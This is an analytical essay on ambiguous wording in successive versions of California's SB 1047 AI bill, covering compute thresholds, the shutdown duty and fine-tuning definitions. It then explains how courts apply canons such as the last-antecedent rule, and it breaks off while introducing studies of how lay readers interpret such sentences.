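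The phrase "similar performance" added to the ambiguity because the sentence left out what the performance had to be similar to. Presumably the drafters meant the performance of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. On the first reading of "in 2024", a 2026 model far ahead of anything from 2024 would then have met neither condition, because its performance would be much better rather than similar. The bill would not have covered the strongest models, which it was written to regulate.

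The March 20 amendments split the definition into two criteria. The first was the plain threshold of 10^26 operations, still followed by "in 2024". The second covered a model trained with enough computing power that one could expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because of the words "or greater", a 2025 model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have met the second criterion, even though its date might have made it fail the first. The Senate Judiciary Committee admitted in a footnote that leaving "in 2024" in the first criterion was a mistake, but the mistake did little harm, and the bill's April 8 text removed the phrase.

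The footnote called for removing "in 2024" only from the first criterion. The second criterion still had the phrase in the California Legislature's April 16 text, where it fixed the standard of comparison at 2024 performance. Suppose that in 2026 better methods let a company match a 2024 model trained on just over 10^26 operations while using only 2 × 10^25. With the phrase, the company's model meets the second criterion. Without it, the model is compared with one trained on just over 10^26 operations using 2026 methods, which would be much better, so the company's model falls short. Keeping the phrase would therefore have extended the bill to models trained with less and less computing power as methods improved.

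Even in the second criterion, "in 2024" could be read two ways. It stood between "operations" and "as assessed using benchmarks", so 2024 could be the year of training or the year of assessment. The ambiguity has hardly any consequences, because the standard stays at the 2024 level under both readings, which differ only on whether to use the tests of 2024 or later ones.

The words "sufficiently large" were a bigger problem, but the problem was vagueness. The second criterion depended on whether a developer had used computing power "sufficiently large" to make the performance likely. That sentence has one structure but an unclear boundary. One could look only at the operation count and consider how well models of that size usually perform, or reason that any model that performs that well must have had enough computing power. The company with the 2 × 10^25 model would prefer the first approach.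 The Judiciary Committee's staff apparently took the second, since their summary describes models with similar expected performance and leaves out computing power.

The California Legislature's June 5 text removed all of this by dropping the performance test and requiring both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. Its phrase "the cost of that quantity of computing power" was clumsy but clear. Its requirement that the developer assess cloud prices "at the time of training" was less clear, since training can last for months while prices fall. The rewrite that the Assembly committee proposed on June 18 fixed the date at the start of training, but it also shortened the clear phrase to "the cost of which". That change was harmless in the definition of a covered model, but the drafters used the short phrase again in August, where it caused more trouble.

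### Four versions of "full shutdown"

The shutdown duty drew the loudest complaints from people who release open models. The drafters defined "full shutdown" in four ways:

| Text | What the developer had to be able to stop | The limit on whose copies |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 until June 5 | A covered model with all its copies and derivatives | Devices held by "a person" |
| June 5 | The same | Devices held by "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster", with an exception for some licences |
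| June 18 proposal and July 3 | "Any" of three things: training, a covered model, its derivatives | "Controlled by a developer", on the derivatives only |
| August 22 and enrolled bill | "All" of the same three things | "Controlled by a developer", on the model and the derivatives |

The bill defined "person" as an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental group, so devices in the possession of "a person" are nearly all the computers in the world except those that governments own. Similarly, a school rule that teachers must be able to collect all phones in the possession of "a pupil" covers every pupil's phone, not just one particular pupil's. Read the same way, the spring text required a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model, including copies on strangers' laptops.

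There was a narrower reading, on which "a person" meant whoever had the duty. It has something going for it. Both developers and operators of computing clusters had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, so the drafters may have wanted one phrase to serve for either. On the broad reading, too, the limit excludes almost nothing, and drafters don't usually add a limit for no reason. Still, the broad reading is the more natural one, and a developer who feared it in April was reading the words normally. (Opponents didn't invent the nickname "kill switch" out of thin air either. The Judiciary Committee's staff used it in their own summary of the duty for the April 2 hearing.)

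The June 5 text specified whose devices counted, but it created a new ambiguity. If a company publishes its model's weights and a stranger runs them in a rented data center large enough to be a "computing cluster", the model is now on machines in the possession of a person that operates a computing cluster. The text could mean that each party had to be able to stop the model on its own machines, or that each had to be able to stop it on all the machines either party held.

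An exception to the shutdown requirement covered most open releases. It applied to models obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. This means a standard public licence that anyone may accept, which is how companies usually release open models. But the exception applied to "a covered model to which access was granted" under such a licence, and "a covered model" could mean either the licensee's copy or the model itself. If it meant the model itself, a company that published its weights no longer needed to be able to shut down even the copies on its own servers.

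The California Chamber of Commerce called the exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The Chamber's quotation of the exception, as reproduced in the Assembly committee's analysis, miscopies "granted" in the June 5 text as "created".

The committee's June 18 rewrite replaced the earlier wording with a numbered list: the "training of a covered model", "a covered model", and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". Each item had its own numbered line, and the phrase about control was inside the third, so under ordinary grammar it can't modify the second. This differs from a phrase like "teachers, nurses and students with a library card", where the card requirement might apply to everyone. The list limited derivatives to those that a developer controlled but put no such limit on covered models, which is a gap in the drafting rather than an ambiguity.

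Another part of the bill did contain an ambiguous trailing modifier. It required developers to secure "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer" against theft and misuse. Because the words run together in one line, "controlled by the developer" can modify both nouns or only the second. The ambiguity made little practical difference, since a company can hardly guard a copy it doesn't have.

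The size of the gap in the June list depends on whether a downloaded copy counts as a covered model. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "covered model derivative", so a download fell under the third item, and the developer had to be able to stop it only if "a developer" controlled it. But a download is also an AI model that somebody trained with more than 10^26 operations. If that made it a covered model too, the second item applied, and that item had no such limit. The word "book" is ambiguous in the same way, since "I wrote that book" is about the work and "I dropped that book" is about one copy. The separate entry for copies favors the narrow reading, in which a download is only a derivative. The committee's staff assumed this reading when they wrote that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for rogue models "they themselves control", although the text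 in the same document did not yet have that limit for covered models.

The June list was also ambiguous because it defined full shutdown as stopping "any of the following". A developer who could halt only training could claim to have the ability that the bill required. The other reading, which the word "full" supports, is that the developer must be able to stop all three items on the list.

In August the drafters changed "any" to "all" and added "controlled by a developer" to the second item. This settled the two main questions. Two loose ends remained in the enrolled bill:

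- The definition refers to models controlled by "a developer", while the duties elsewhere in the California Legislature's final text refer to "the developer". Suppose company A publishes its weights and company B does enough fine-tuning to become a developer itself. B also keeps an untouched copy of A's model. That copy is "controlled by a developer", though not by A, so on a literal reading A must be able to shut it down. This is the spring problem again, reduced from everybody in the world to a handful of large firms.
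- Operators of computing clusters had to be able to carry out a full shutdown of a customer's "resources". By definition, though, a full shutdown stops models and training. This was merely careless.

The bill also left "controlled" undefined, and the word is vague in borderline cases. A company clearly controls a model on its own servers but not a copy that a stranger has downloaded. It is less clear whether the company controls a copy that a business customer runs under a contract that lets the company withdraw it. The spring text at least mentioned devices "remotely provided by agreement".

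The earlier versions of SB 1047 were ambiguous. The final text supported Brookings's view that developers needed a shutdown switch only for models they controlled, but the spring text did not. If the spring text had one clear meaning, it was the one open-source developers feared.

### Did fine-tuning make someone a "developer"?

Early versions of SB 1047 defined a developer as a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, which covers a student who makes one for homework. But the main duties fell on developers of covered models that were not derivatives, and until June a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative no matter how much computation went into the fine-tuning. The definition of a derivative excluded only "entirely independently trained" models. Read literally, the April text would have allowed a company to spend a billion dollars fine-tuning somebody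 else's model without being subject to most of the bill.

The June 5 text was meant to prevent this. A fine-tuned model was no longer a derivative if the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. The company that fine-tuned it then had duties only if the new model was a covered model, which depended on whether its training had used more than 10^26 operations. The text left unclear whether the original training counted toward that total. Suppose the original took 2 × 10^26 operations and a second company adds 6 × 10^25, which is 30 percent. If only the new work counts, the total is below the threshold and the second company has no duties. If the original training counts as well, the total is 2.6 × 10^26 and the company is covered. This was a real ambiguity about who had to comply, and it lasted about two weeks.

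The committee's rewrite replaced the percentage with a fixed number. In the July 3 text, a developer was a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either by training a model with a "sufficient" quantity of computing power or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with a sufficient quantity "pursuant to subdivision (e)". Subdivision (e) defined "covered model" and set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, so "sufficient" was more specific there than it sounds. The subdivision gave no dollar figure.

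The bill's text was clear that fine-tuning could make someone a developer whatever it cost, but only above a set amount of computation. The law firm Orrick (2024) read it that way on July 19. Its summary gives the $100 million test for newly trained models, then adds fine-tuned models above 3 × 10^25 operations with no cost attached. The committee staff were less precise. Their plain-language summary describes the second way to become a developer as fine-tuning "an existing model", without the word "covered". Elsewhere they wrote that the requirements affected only models costing over $100 million to train, which leaves out a company that spent far less on fine-tuning.

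The bill's thresholds for new models imply a price of $30 million for a fine-tune that just meets its computing threshold. At that price, the $10 million floor that the Legislature added in August made no difference. Computing would have to become two thirds cheaper before the floor exempted anyone.

A less obvious fault in the July text also concerned copies. The term "covered model" had to include them in one definition and exclude them in another. The definition of a developer mentioned only the fine-tuning of "an existing covered model", so fine-tuning a downloaded open model could make a company a developer only if the download counted as a covered model. But the shutdown duty left strangers' downloads alone only if a download was a derivative and not a covered model.

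The August text fixed this by letting a developer start from a "covered model or covered model derivative". It also required computing power "and cost" above the amounts in subdivision (e), so a person who spent $8 million on fine-tuning was clearly not a developer. Two small inconsistencies remained. Subdivision (e) still mentioned only fine-tuning a covered model, not a derivative. It also covered models fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 operations, while the definition of a developer required more than that. Fine-tuning with exactly that number of operations would have produced a covered model without a developer, though this was unlikely to matter in practice.

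### The fine-tuning clause in the enrolled bill

The best example of a sentence with two structures is one that the drafters created in August. Under the July text, every fine-tuned copy of a covered model went into one of two groups. With 3 × 10^25 operations or more, it was a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning took over responsibility for it. With no more than 3 × 10^25, it was a covered model derivative, and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. (At exactly that number it was both.)

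Then the Legislature added the $10 million floor. This was simple in the definition of a covered model, where a fine-tune now had to meet both the computing power and cost thresholds. But the drafters put nearly the same cost clause into the definition of a derivative. A derivative was now a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. The word "not" clearly applies to the number of operations, and the question is whether it also applies to the cost.

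On one reading, "the cost of which" refers back to the computing power used in the fine-tuning, and the cost is a separate condition that "not" doesn't touch:

- The fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer, **and** it cost more than $10 million.

On the other, the cost clause belongs with the "operations" just before it, inside the phrase that "not exceeding" governs. The threshold is then a package of operations and cost together, and a fine-tune is a derivative unless it exceeds the whole package:

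- The fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer, **or** it cost $10 million or less.

Four invented fine-tunes show the difference. (The prices are chosen to separate the readings. At the price that the bill's thresholds for new models imply, the first would really cost about a million dollars, which changes none of the answers.)

| Fine-tune | New covered model? | Derivative if the cost is a separate condition? | Derivative if "not" governs both? |
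|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, $1,000 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, $12 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $8 million | No | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $15 million | Yes | No | No |

The drafters must have wanted the last column, where every fine-tune that isn't a new covered model is a derivative, as in July. In the third column, the first and third fine-tunes are neither. Under that reading, the bill would have treated a $12 million fine-tune as a version of the original model and ignored the $1,000 one, although almost all real fine-tuning is cheap.

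The grammar favors the reading with the bad result. "A quantity of computing power, the cost of which exceeds $10 million" is ordinary English, while the other reading needs the cost clause to describe a threshold. That reading is even harder to sustain in the parallel sentence for 2027 onward, where a state agency would set the threshold. "A threshold determined by the agency, the cost of which" makes no sense unless "which" refers to the computing power. A reader has to choose between the sentence's grammar and its evident purpose, and this does not settle which a court would choose.

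The choice of reading matters because it changes how far the company that trained the original model must answer for a hobbyist's fine-tuned version. The hobbyist who spends $1,000 on fine-tuning is not a developer on any reading of the August text and has no duties under it. The final text required the original company to take reasonable care to avoid producing a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A $1,000 fine-tune that strips out a model's safeguards is about the most obvious way for an open model to become dangerous, but on the first reading the fine-tuning category doesn't include it.

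Three other parts of the bill would have limited the damage:

- The definition of a derivative had a separate entry for a copy "combined with other software". Almost any model that people actually use is part of some program, so many cheap fine-tunes would have come back in by that route.
- Critical harm included harm that the covered model itself had "materially enabled". A prosecutor could have argued that the original model enabled whatever the altered copy did.
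- A developer's safety plan had to assess the risks of post-training modifications, and that term included fine-tuning without any threshold.

The first reading also opens a loophole, at least on paper. The final text defined "fine-tuning" as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a covered model derivative. Suppose a company first does a $1,000 fine-tune, and the result is neither of these. The company's next round, using 4 × 10^25 operations and costing $15 million, then isn't "fine-tuning" in the bill's sense, and the product isn't a covered model. A judge would probably have rejected this argument, and the entry for combined software might have blocked it anyway, but a careful drafter would have closed the loophole.

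All of this rests on the bill's wording alone, since the governor vetoed it and no court ever had to interpret it. The cost clause may have got through partly because the Assembly committee's staff, Howard and Andreessen Horowitz all wrote their close readings before it was added. The wording in the California Legislature's August 22 text is the same as in the enrolled bill, so nobody corrected it in the last week before the vote. A few words would have fixed it: "using 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer, or at a cost of $10 million or less".

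### Which passages had two readings

Sorted by the kind of fault, the disputed passages look like this:

| Passage | In the text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations "in 2024" | February 7 to April 8 | Ambiguous, by admitted mistake |
| Performance similar to a 2024 model | March 20 to June 5 | Broad and vague; its two grammatical readings gave nearly the same result |
| Shutdown on devices held by "a person" | February 7 to June 5 | Ambiguous, with the broad reading more natural |
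| Shutdown of "any" of three things | June to August | Ambiguous |
| Shutdown of "a covered model", with no mention of control | June to August | Careless; one grammatical structure, but unclear whether copies counted |
| Operations counted for a fine-tuned model | June 5 to June 20 | Ambiguous |
| Fine-tuners as developers, with no minimum cost | June to August | Clear and broad |
| Derivatives and the $10 million clause | August to the end | Ambiguous |

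The clause about "a person" could have given developers of open models a duty they could not perform. Most of the other ambiguities, including the one that survived into the enrolled bill, could have helped developers avoid its requirements. Apart from a stray "in 2024" that was later removed, the number that decided whether a new model was covered was clear from the start. Complaints that the bill was ambiguous about *which newly trained models* it covered had some basis while it included the performance test, but very little after June 5. Complaints about the shutdown duty had a basis in the wording until August.

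## How a court would choose between two readings

If the June 2024 version of SB 1047 had become law, someone would eventually have asked a judge whether the words "controlled by a developer" limited the whole shutdown list or only its last item. American judges have answered such questions since the 1790s, and their methods give a fair idea of which reading would have won.

### Five rules about lists

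The best-known canon for lists is the last-antecedent canon, under which a limiting phrase ordinarily applies only to the word or phrase right before it. On the café's sign for teachers, nurses and students with a library card, only the students would need a card. The series-qualifier canon instead applies the phrase to every item, so teachers and nurses would need one too.

Bryan Garner, a writer on legal usage, and Justice Antonin Scalia named the second canon in *Reading Law*, their 2012 book on interpretation. In *When you get blasted by your own canon*, Garner gives the example of a request for "any toy, doll or board game in the closet over there". Hardly anyone would think this included a doll in another room. But the canon applies only when the items are parallel and the phrase makes sense with each of them. Kagan (2016), in *Lockhart v. United States*, illustrated this limit with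 a friend who hopes to meet "a President, Supreme Court Justice, or actor involved with Star Wars", where "involved with Star Wars" describes only the actor.

Three other rules often come up alongside these two:

| Rule | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Last-antecedent canon | A limiting phrase follows several words it could modify | It ordinarily modifies only the nearest |
| Series-qualifier canon | The items form one parallel list, and the phrase makes sense with each | It normally modifies them all |
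| Comma rule | A comma separates the phrase from the list | This is evidence that it modifies them all |
| Scope-of-subparts canon | The list has separately numbered or lettered parts | A phrase inside one part modifies only words in that part |
| Rule against surplus words | One reading leaves some words with nothing to do | Courts prefer a reading that gives every word a job |

The comma rule is shaky. Kimble (2015), in *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent, the Example in Barnhart*, cites the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The comma before "without" fits the rule, but readers would understand that due process protects life as well as property even if the comma weren't there.

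The scope-of-subparts canon matters most for SB 1047, but courts have a poor record of applying it. A federal law on compensation for victims of child pornography has six lettered items, ending with "any other losses suffered by the victim as a proximate result of the offense". Courts had to decide whether the first five, such as medical costs, also had to be a proximate result. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that Kimble counted said yes, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2014 in *Paroline v. United States*. According to Kimble, only the court that said no paid attention to the lettering.

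Lawyers tend to forget that the rule against surplus words helps only if the competing reading gives effect to every word, as Kagan noted, quoting an earlier decision. If both readings make some words redundant, a court can't use the rule to choose between them.

### Three federal cases

Pauline Thomas had been an elevator operator for six years when her job disappeared in 1995. She applied for disability benefits, which were available only to people who could do neither their "previous work" nor "any other kind of substantial gainful work which exists in the national economy". The government found that she could still run an elevator and turned her down. Thomas argued that elevator operator jobs no longer existed in significant numbers.

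In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could read "which exists in the national economy" as limiting only the other work a disability claimant could do, not the claimant's previous job. Justice Scalia, writing for the court, compared the law to parents who warn their son that they will punish him if he throws a party or engages "in any other activity that damages the ...". He thought that a son who threw a party without damaging the house could hardly escape punishment, since the parents may have banned parties outright to avoid arguing about damage.

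Lawyers cite *Barnhart v. Thomas* as the leading authority for the last-antecedent canon, but the Court deferred to the agency that ran the benefits program and asked only whether the agency's reading was reasonable. It expressly left open whether the statute required that reading. Scalia also wrote that other signs of meaning can overcome the canon.

Kimble also doubted the example and put it to twelve colleagues who teach legal writing. Four thought the son would be punished, and eight found the warning ambiguous. When Kimble asked them to suppose that the parents cared only about damage, four of the eight decided the son would not be punished. Twelve of Kimble's colleagues are a weak sample, but they read legal sentences for a living, and most of them found the warning less clear than Scalia did.

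In *Lockhart v. United States*, Avondale Lockhart had pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography. He faced a ten-year minimum sentence if a state had earlier convicted him of "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". New York had convicted him of sexual abuse, but the victim was an adult. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that "involving a minor or ward" limited only the last offense in the list, so the minimum applied.

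Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion began with the last-antecedent canon, under which a limiting phrase usually modifies only the item just before it. If the manager of the Yankees asks his scouts for a catcher, a shortstop or a pitcher from last year's champion Kansas City Royals, they will look for catchers on any team. But she relied more on context. A chapter of the federal criminal code already had sections on aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, and sexual abuse of a minor or ward, in the same order as the three offenses in the disputed list. Applying the limiting phrase to all three would also have made them near synonyms.

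Kagan, whom Justice Breyer joined, thought any ordinary reader would apply the phrase to the earlier items in the list too. She pointed out that the federal chapter had four offenses, not three, which makes it a poor template. The majority's reading also made words redundant, because abusive sexual conduct involving a minor is already sexual abuse. A Senate report from the year Congress wrote the list summarized the state offenses as "any State child abuse law", but the majority answered that this description was incomplete. Kagan seems to have been right about ordinary English. The dispute over the report matters more here, since SB 1047 also came with an official summary that was narrower than the bill's text.

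*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) concerned a technical definition, as the SB 1047 disputes did. A 1991 law restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. The law defines this as equipment with the capacity to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and to dial those numbers. Noah Duguid sued Facebook over automatic text messages, which its system sent to stored numbers without using a number generator. If the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied only to "produce", the system could be an autodialer, but if it also applied to "store", the system was not one.

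Garner argued Duguid's case himself, opposing the canon he had helped to name, and lost. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes the majority's conclusion that the phrase modifies both verbs. Sotomayor wrote the opinion and applied the canon Garner opposed, although she had applied the last-antecedent canon in her *Lockhart* opinion. The last-antecedent canon would not have helped Duguid either because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021) explains, the words nearest to the phrase were "telephone numbers to be called", not "produce".

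The Court was also troubled that Duguid's reading would have classified virtually all modern cell phones as autodialers and exposed their owners to liability for ordinary use. Justice Alito agreed with the result but objected to the majority's "heavy reliance" on the canon, as SCOTUSblog reported. The decision depended on how the Court read seven words at the end of a clause, and specialists told Garner that it eliminated about 70 percent of liability claims over autodialed calls.

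In both of her opinions, Sotomayor used a canon to reach a reading and then used the rest of the law to defend it, which is a good reason not to predict the outcome of a case from the canon alone.

### How California courts go about it

SB 1047 would have been a California law, so the state's courts would have had the final say on its meaning. Their leading statement of the last-antecedent canon is in *White v. County of Sacramento* (Bird 1982). The county had moved deputy sheriff Robert White from detective work back to patrol because of poor performance, and he lost a 5 percent pay allowance as a result. Police officers had a right to appeal a "punitive action", which the law defined as any step that could result in "dismissal, demotion, suspension, reduction in salary, written reprimand, or transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that "for purposes of punishment" applied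 to the whole list and that it hadn't meant to punish White.

Chief Justice Bird, writing for a unanimous court, began with the canon, which confined the phrase to "transfer". No comma set the phrase off from the list, so the comma rule gave the county no help. She then considered two exceptions:

- The phrase may apply "as much to the first and other words as to the last". It did not here, because a reprimand is already a punishment, and "written reprimand for purposes of punishment" would waste words.
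- The sense of the whole act may require the wider reading. Here the act's purpose was to keep relations between officers and their employers stable, and more appeals served it better.

White got his appeal. Bird added in a footnote that the Legislature had lengthened the list of appealable actions while the bill was pending, which also supported him. Bird began with the canon but tested it against the statute's wording and purpose, another statute, and the amendments before relying on it.

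Forty years later the same court gave the canon less weight. Yahoo's insurance covered "publication, in any manner, of material that violates a person's right of privacy", and Yahoo wanted it to cover lawsuits over unsolicited text messages. A federal judge applied the last-antecedent canon, concluded that the *material* had to violate somebody's privacy, and dismissed Yahoo's case. In *Yahoo Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA*, Jenkins (2022) found that "that violates" might equally describe the whole act of publishing the material. The canon "does not resolve the ambiguity", the court held, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Brisbois. Because this was a contract, the court next considered what the customer could reasonably expect, but its skepticism about the canon carries over easily enough to statutes.

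*Ambiguity Times Three* (Raphael, 2025), a column by a justice of the California Court of Appeal, explains that judges look at legislative history, purpose and public policy only if a statute's words allow more than one reasonable reading. The column discusses six 2024 decisions in which the California Supreme Court found a statute ambiguous, and in five of them the court looked at the legislative history. In one, *Naranjo v. Spectrum Security Services*, the question was what the words "knowing and intentional" modified. In another, *People v. Reynoza*, the history didn't help, so the court gave the benefit of the doubt to the criminal defendant. An AI developer could hardly have relied on that rule, because the shutdown duty carried civil penalties.

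Committee analyses are a routine part of legislative history in California. In *Kaufman & Broad v. Performance Plastering* (2005), the state's Court of Appeal listed them among the documents that lawyers may put before a judge. It excluded letters that never reached the Legislature as a whole. A court would therefore probably have given little weight to Senator Wiener's public letters to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz and a good deal of weight to the Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

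### The June shutdown list

The June list had three numbered items: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, 10,000 strangers download them, and the state's attorney general claims that the company must be able to shut down all 10,000 copies. The company replies that it only has to be able to shut down the copies it controls.

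A judge would first ask which item "controlled by a developer" modifies, and nearly all the evidence points to the third. The nearest noun is in that item, no comma sets the phrase off, and each item has its own number and ends with a period. Applying the phrase to the first item would add nothing, since a person becomes a developer by training a covered model. Bird refused to accept the same kind of redundancy in *White*.

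The company has two answers, neither very good. One is the first exception in *White*, since "controlled by a developer" fits a covered model as well as a derivative. The other is *Paroline*, in which the Supreme Court applied a phrase in the last lettered item of a list to the earlier items. But that phrase belonged to a catch-all, "any other losses", which the June list lacks, and the words "any other" suggest a comparison with everything before them.

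So the attorney general's reading prevails at the first step. The critics who complained that the second item has no limit had read the grammar correctly.

The company's better argument is about the noun. Since even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, the company can argue that a download belongs only under the third item. The rule against surplus words helps here. Suppose 9,000 of the strangers leave their copies unmodified and 1,000 do some cheap fine-tuning.

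| If "a covered model" includes | The company must be able to stop | What "controlled by a developer" does |
|---|---|---|
| Every download, altered or not | All 10,000 | Nothing |
| Unaltered downloads only | The 9,000 | Excuses only the 1,000 altered copies |
| No downloads | None of them | Excuses all 10,000 |

Under the first interpretation, the limit has no effect. Under the second, it has an odd one, because the company must be able to halt unaltered copies but not altered ones, even if their new owners have removed the safeguards. A legislature is unlikely to design a safety law that way. Under the third interpretation, the second item covers the model that the company trained and holds, and the third item covers the company's own copies and variants. Every word then has some effect, which meets Kagan's condition for using the rule.

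Other parts of the June text support the company's reading. The duties to report safety incidents and to file yearly certificates both paired the covered model with "any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". If "covered model" already included copies downloaded by strangers, a company that learned someone had stolen a copy from a stranger's laptop would have had 72 hours to report it to the state.

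The attorney general still has one strong point. The definition of a developer worked for open models only if a download *was* a covered model. Raphael calls this kind of clash contextual ambiguity, in which each provision is clear by itself but they conflict when read together. The ambiguity would have allowed a California judge to consider the legislative history.

The legislative history supports the company's reading. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the rewrite would let developers build the shutdown ability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model itself. A company cannot put such a switch on other people's hardware. In the same analysis, the staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because the models people download would contain no "immutable kill switch".

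Here the grammar and the legislative history conflict. Grammatically, the control limit applies only to derivatives, but the staff's assurance applied it to all "rogue models". Their detailed explanation, fifteen pages later, was closer to the grammar and mentioned only derivatives outside the developer's control. The grammar and the assurance agree only if every download is a derivative. A judge who thought otherwise would have to choose between them. The *Lockhart* majority might have called the assurance an incomplete description and followed the text. A California judge who had already found the text ambiguous would probably have followed the assurance, because it came from the committee that proposed the new wording and appeared in the document that set out that wording.

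In August, the drafters added "controlled by a developer" to the second item. An opponent could also have argued that they would not have added the phrase if the item had already implied it. But legislatures often amend a law to make it clearer, and by August the drafters had heard two months of complaints.

The word "any" in front of the list is easier to interpret. If stopping training alone were enough, the second and third items would have no effect.

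So the company would very likely have won, but its case depended on the noun, the other duties and the committee's analysis. A reader who stopped at the list would have reached the opposite conclusion, and the grammar would have supported it.

### When "not" comes before the list

The last version of the bill had a harder problem in its definition of a derivative, where the "not" in "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations may or may not also apply to the cost clause ("the cost of which" exceeds $10 million). The Supreme Court faced a related question in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). A federal law lets judges go below the minimum sentence for some drug crimes if the defendant "does not have" (A) more than four criminal history points, (B) an earlier three-point offense, "and" (C) an earlier two-point violent offense. Mark Pulsifer had the first two but not the third, and he argued that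 the law excluded only defendants with all three.

"I don't eat meat and fish" normally means the speaker eats neither, while "don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination. In Pulsifer v. United States, six justices, with Kagan writing, accepted that grammar allowed both readings of the sentencing law and held that any one of its three listed conditions disqualified a defendant from relief. They relied mainly on the rule against surplus words. Pulsifer argued that a defendant was disqualified only if all three conditions applied. But anyone with both the three-point offense in (B) and the two-point offense in (C) already has five points, so the condition in (A), having more than four points, would never make a difference.

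Applying *Pulsifer* to SB 1047 makes the ambiguity worse. Even if a judge reads "not" as applying to the cost, a derivative could be either a fine-tune that exceeds neither limit or one that exceeds at most one. A fine-tune that uses 2 × 10^25 operations and costs $12 million exceeds only the cost limit, so it is a derivative on the second reading but not on the first. The rule against surplus words doesn't settle the question, because every word has a function on either reading. The other canons conflict. The nearest noun before "the cost of which" is "operations", which favors applying "not" to the cost, but the comma before the phrase suggests that it refers to something earlier.

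The remaining evidence is purpose and the July text, which covered every fine-tuned copy. Only the "does not exceed both" reading also covers them all. A California judge would probably have adopted it, though this is less certain than the prediction about the shutdown clause because the reading strains the grammar more.

### Are the canons any use?

Kimble thinks the last-antecedent canon has "little weight or value", and tried to measure how much judges rely on it. In early 2014 a research assistant collected the 50 most recent state and federal cases that mentioned it and set aside 11 that did so only in passing. In 28 of the remaining 39, the court attached the modifying phrase to the nearest item. But only one of those 28 decisions relied on the canon alone. It was the main reason in four others and at most a supporting reason in the other 23.

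A deeper complaint is that the canons contradict each other. Kimble's example is "men and women who are tall", where "who are tall" describes only the women under the last-antecedent canon but both groups under the series-qualifier canon. Judge Richard Posner's appeals court made the same point about the compensation law in *Paroline*, writing that "we don't know how to choose between them." Terri LeClercq, whose 2004 article Kimble quotes, says the last-antecedent canon conflicts with other principles of language and has caused as much confusion as the sentences it was meant to clarify. Adams Drafting calls the canon "a convenient fiction" that courts put aside whenever it gets in the way.

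Court rulings can also come too late to help public debate. Congress defined the autodialer in 1991, and the Supreme Court didn't settle what the definition meant until 2021. People arguing about SB 1047 had a few months to decide whether to oppose the bill. A canon of interpretation could suggest how a judge might eventually lean, but only if they knew of it and no competing canon applied.

Scalia and Garner knew that canons can conflict. Kimble quotes their admission that it is "a rare case" in which the two sides don't appeal to different canons. They answered that a judge has to weigh each clue, and that the canons are "helpful, neutral guides" in doing so. Garner denies that he and Scalia invented the series-qualifier canon, since the Supreme Court had applied it to trailing phrases in 1904, 1920 and 1947. They only named something fluent speakers already do. In its reply to Alito, the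 *Duguid* majority defended canons on practical grounds. Difficult ambiguities "will inevitably arise", according to the opinion as quoted by JD Supra, and judges need some way to deal with them.

It is reasonable to have a default, because if drafters know that a trailing phrase will normally attach to the nearest item, they can write with that in mind and readers can rely on it. But two canons with opposite results make a poor default unless everybody agrees on when each applies. People mostly agree in principle on which canon applies to a plain list of parallel nouns, yet the justices in *Lockhart* split six to two over such a list.

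For a default to be shared, drafters must accept it too. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff members who worked on drafting laws. Many accepted the idea behind some canons, such as that words in a list affect one another's meaning, even when they didn't know the canon's name. They were much less receptive to the rule against surplus words. Drafters often repeat themselves on purpose, to cover everything or because a legislator or interest group wants a particular word in the text. The staff members regarded legislative history as the most important guide to a law's meaning after the text itself.

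The survey covered federal staff, and California's drafters may work differently. If they don't, the survey weakens the company's surplus-words argument about the June list, because a limit that has no effect might be there only because somebody asked for it. It strengthens the argument from the committee's analysis by about as much. The company still wins, mostly because of that analysis, which few of the people worried about the kill switch would have read.

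## How people without legal training read such sentences

A judge interpreting the June shutdown list would have had the canons, the rest of the bill and the committee's analysis, while most people who worried about the bill had only a sentence or two. Since 2022, researchers have run several experiments on how people given that little text understand a qualifier at the end of a list. Readers mostly don't follow the last-antecedent canon, under which the qualifier applies only to the last item.

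People who take the whole-list reading of the café's free coffee sign think teachers and nurses need a library card too, while people who take the last-item reading think only students need one.

### Cars, mopeds and trucks

Tobia, Slocum and Nourse ran the largest experiment, published as *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022). They recruited 4,500 people in the United States through the survey company Lucid, with quotas to match the population, and analyzed the answers of the 4,430 who passed their checks. Each person saw short rules in one of three settings: a law, a company's rule for its employees, or a rule made partly of invented words such as "mokah". Because one question might influence the next, the main analysis counted only each person's first answer, which left roughly 65 people per question in both the law and company settings.

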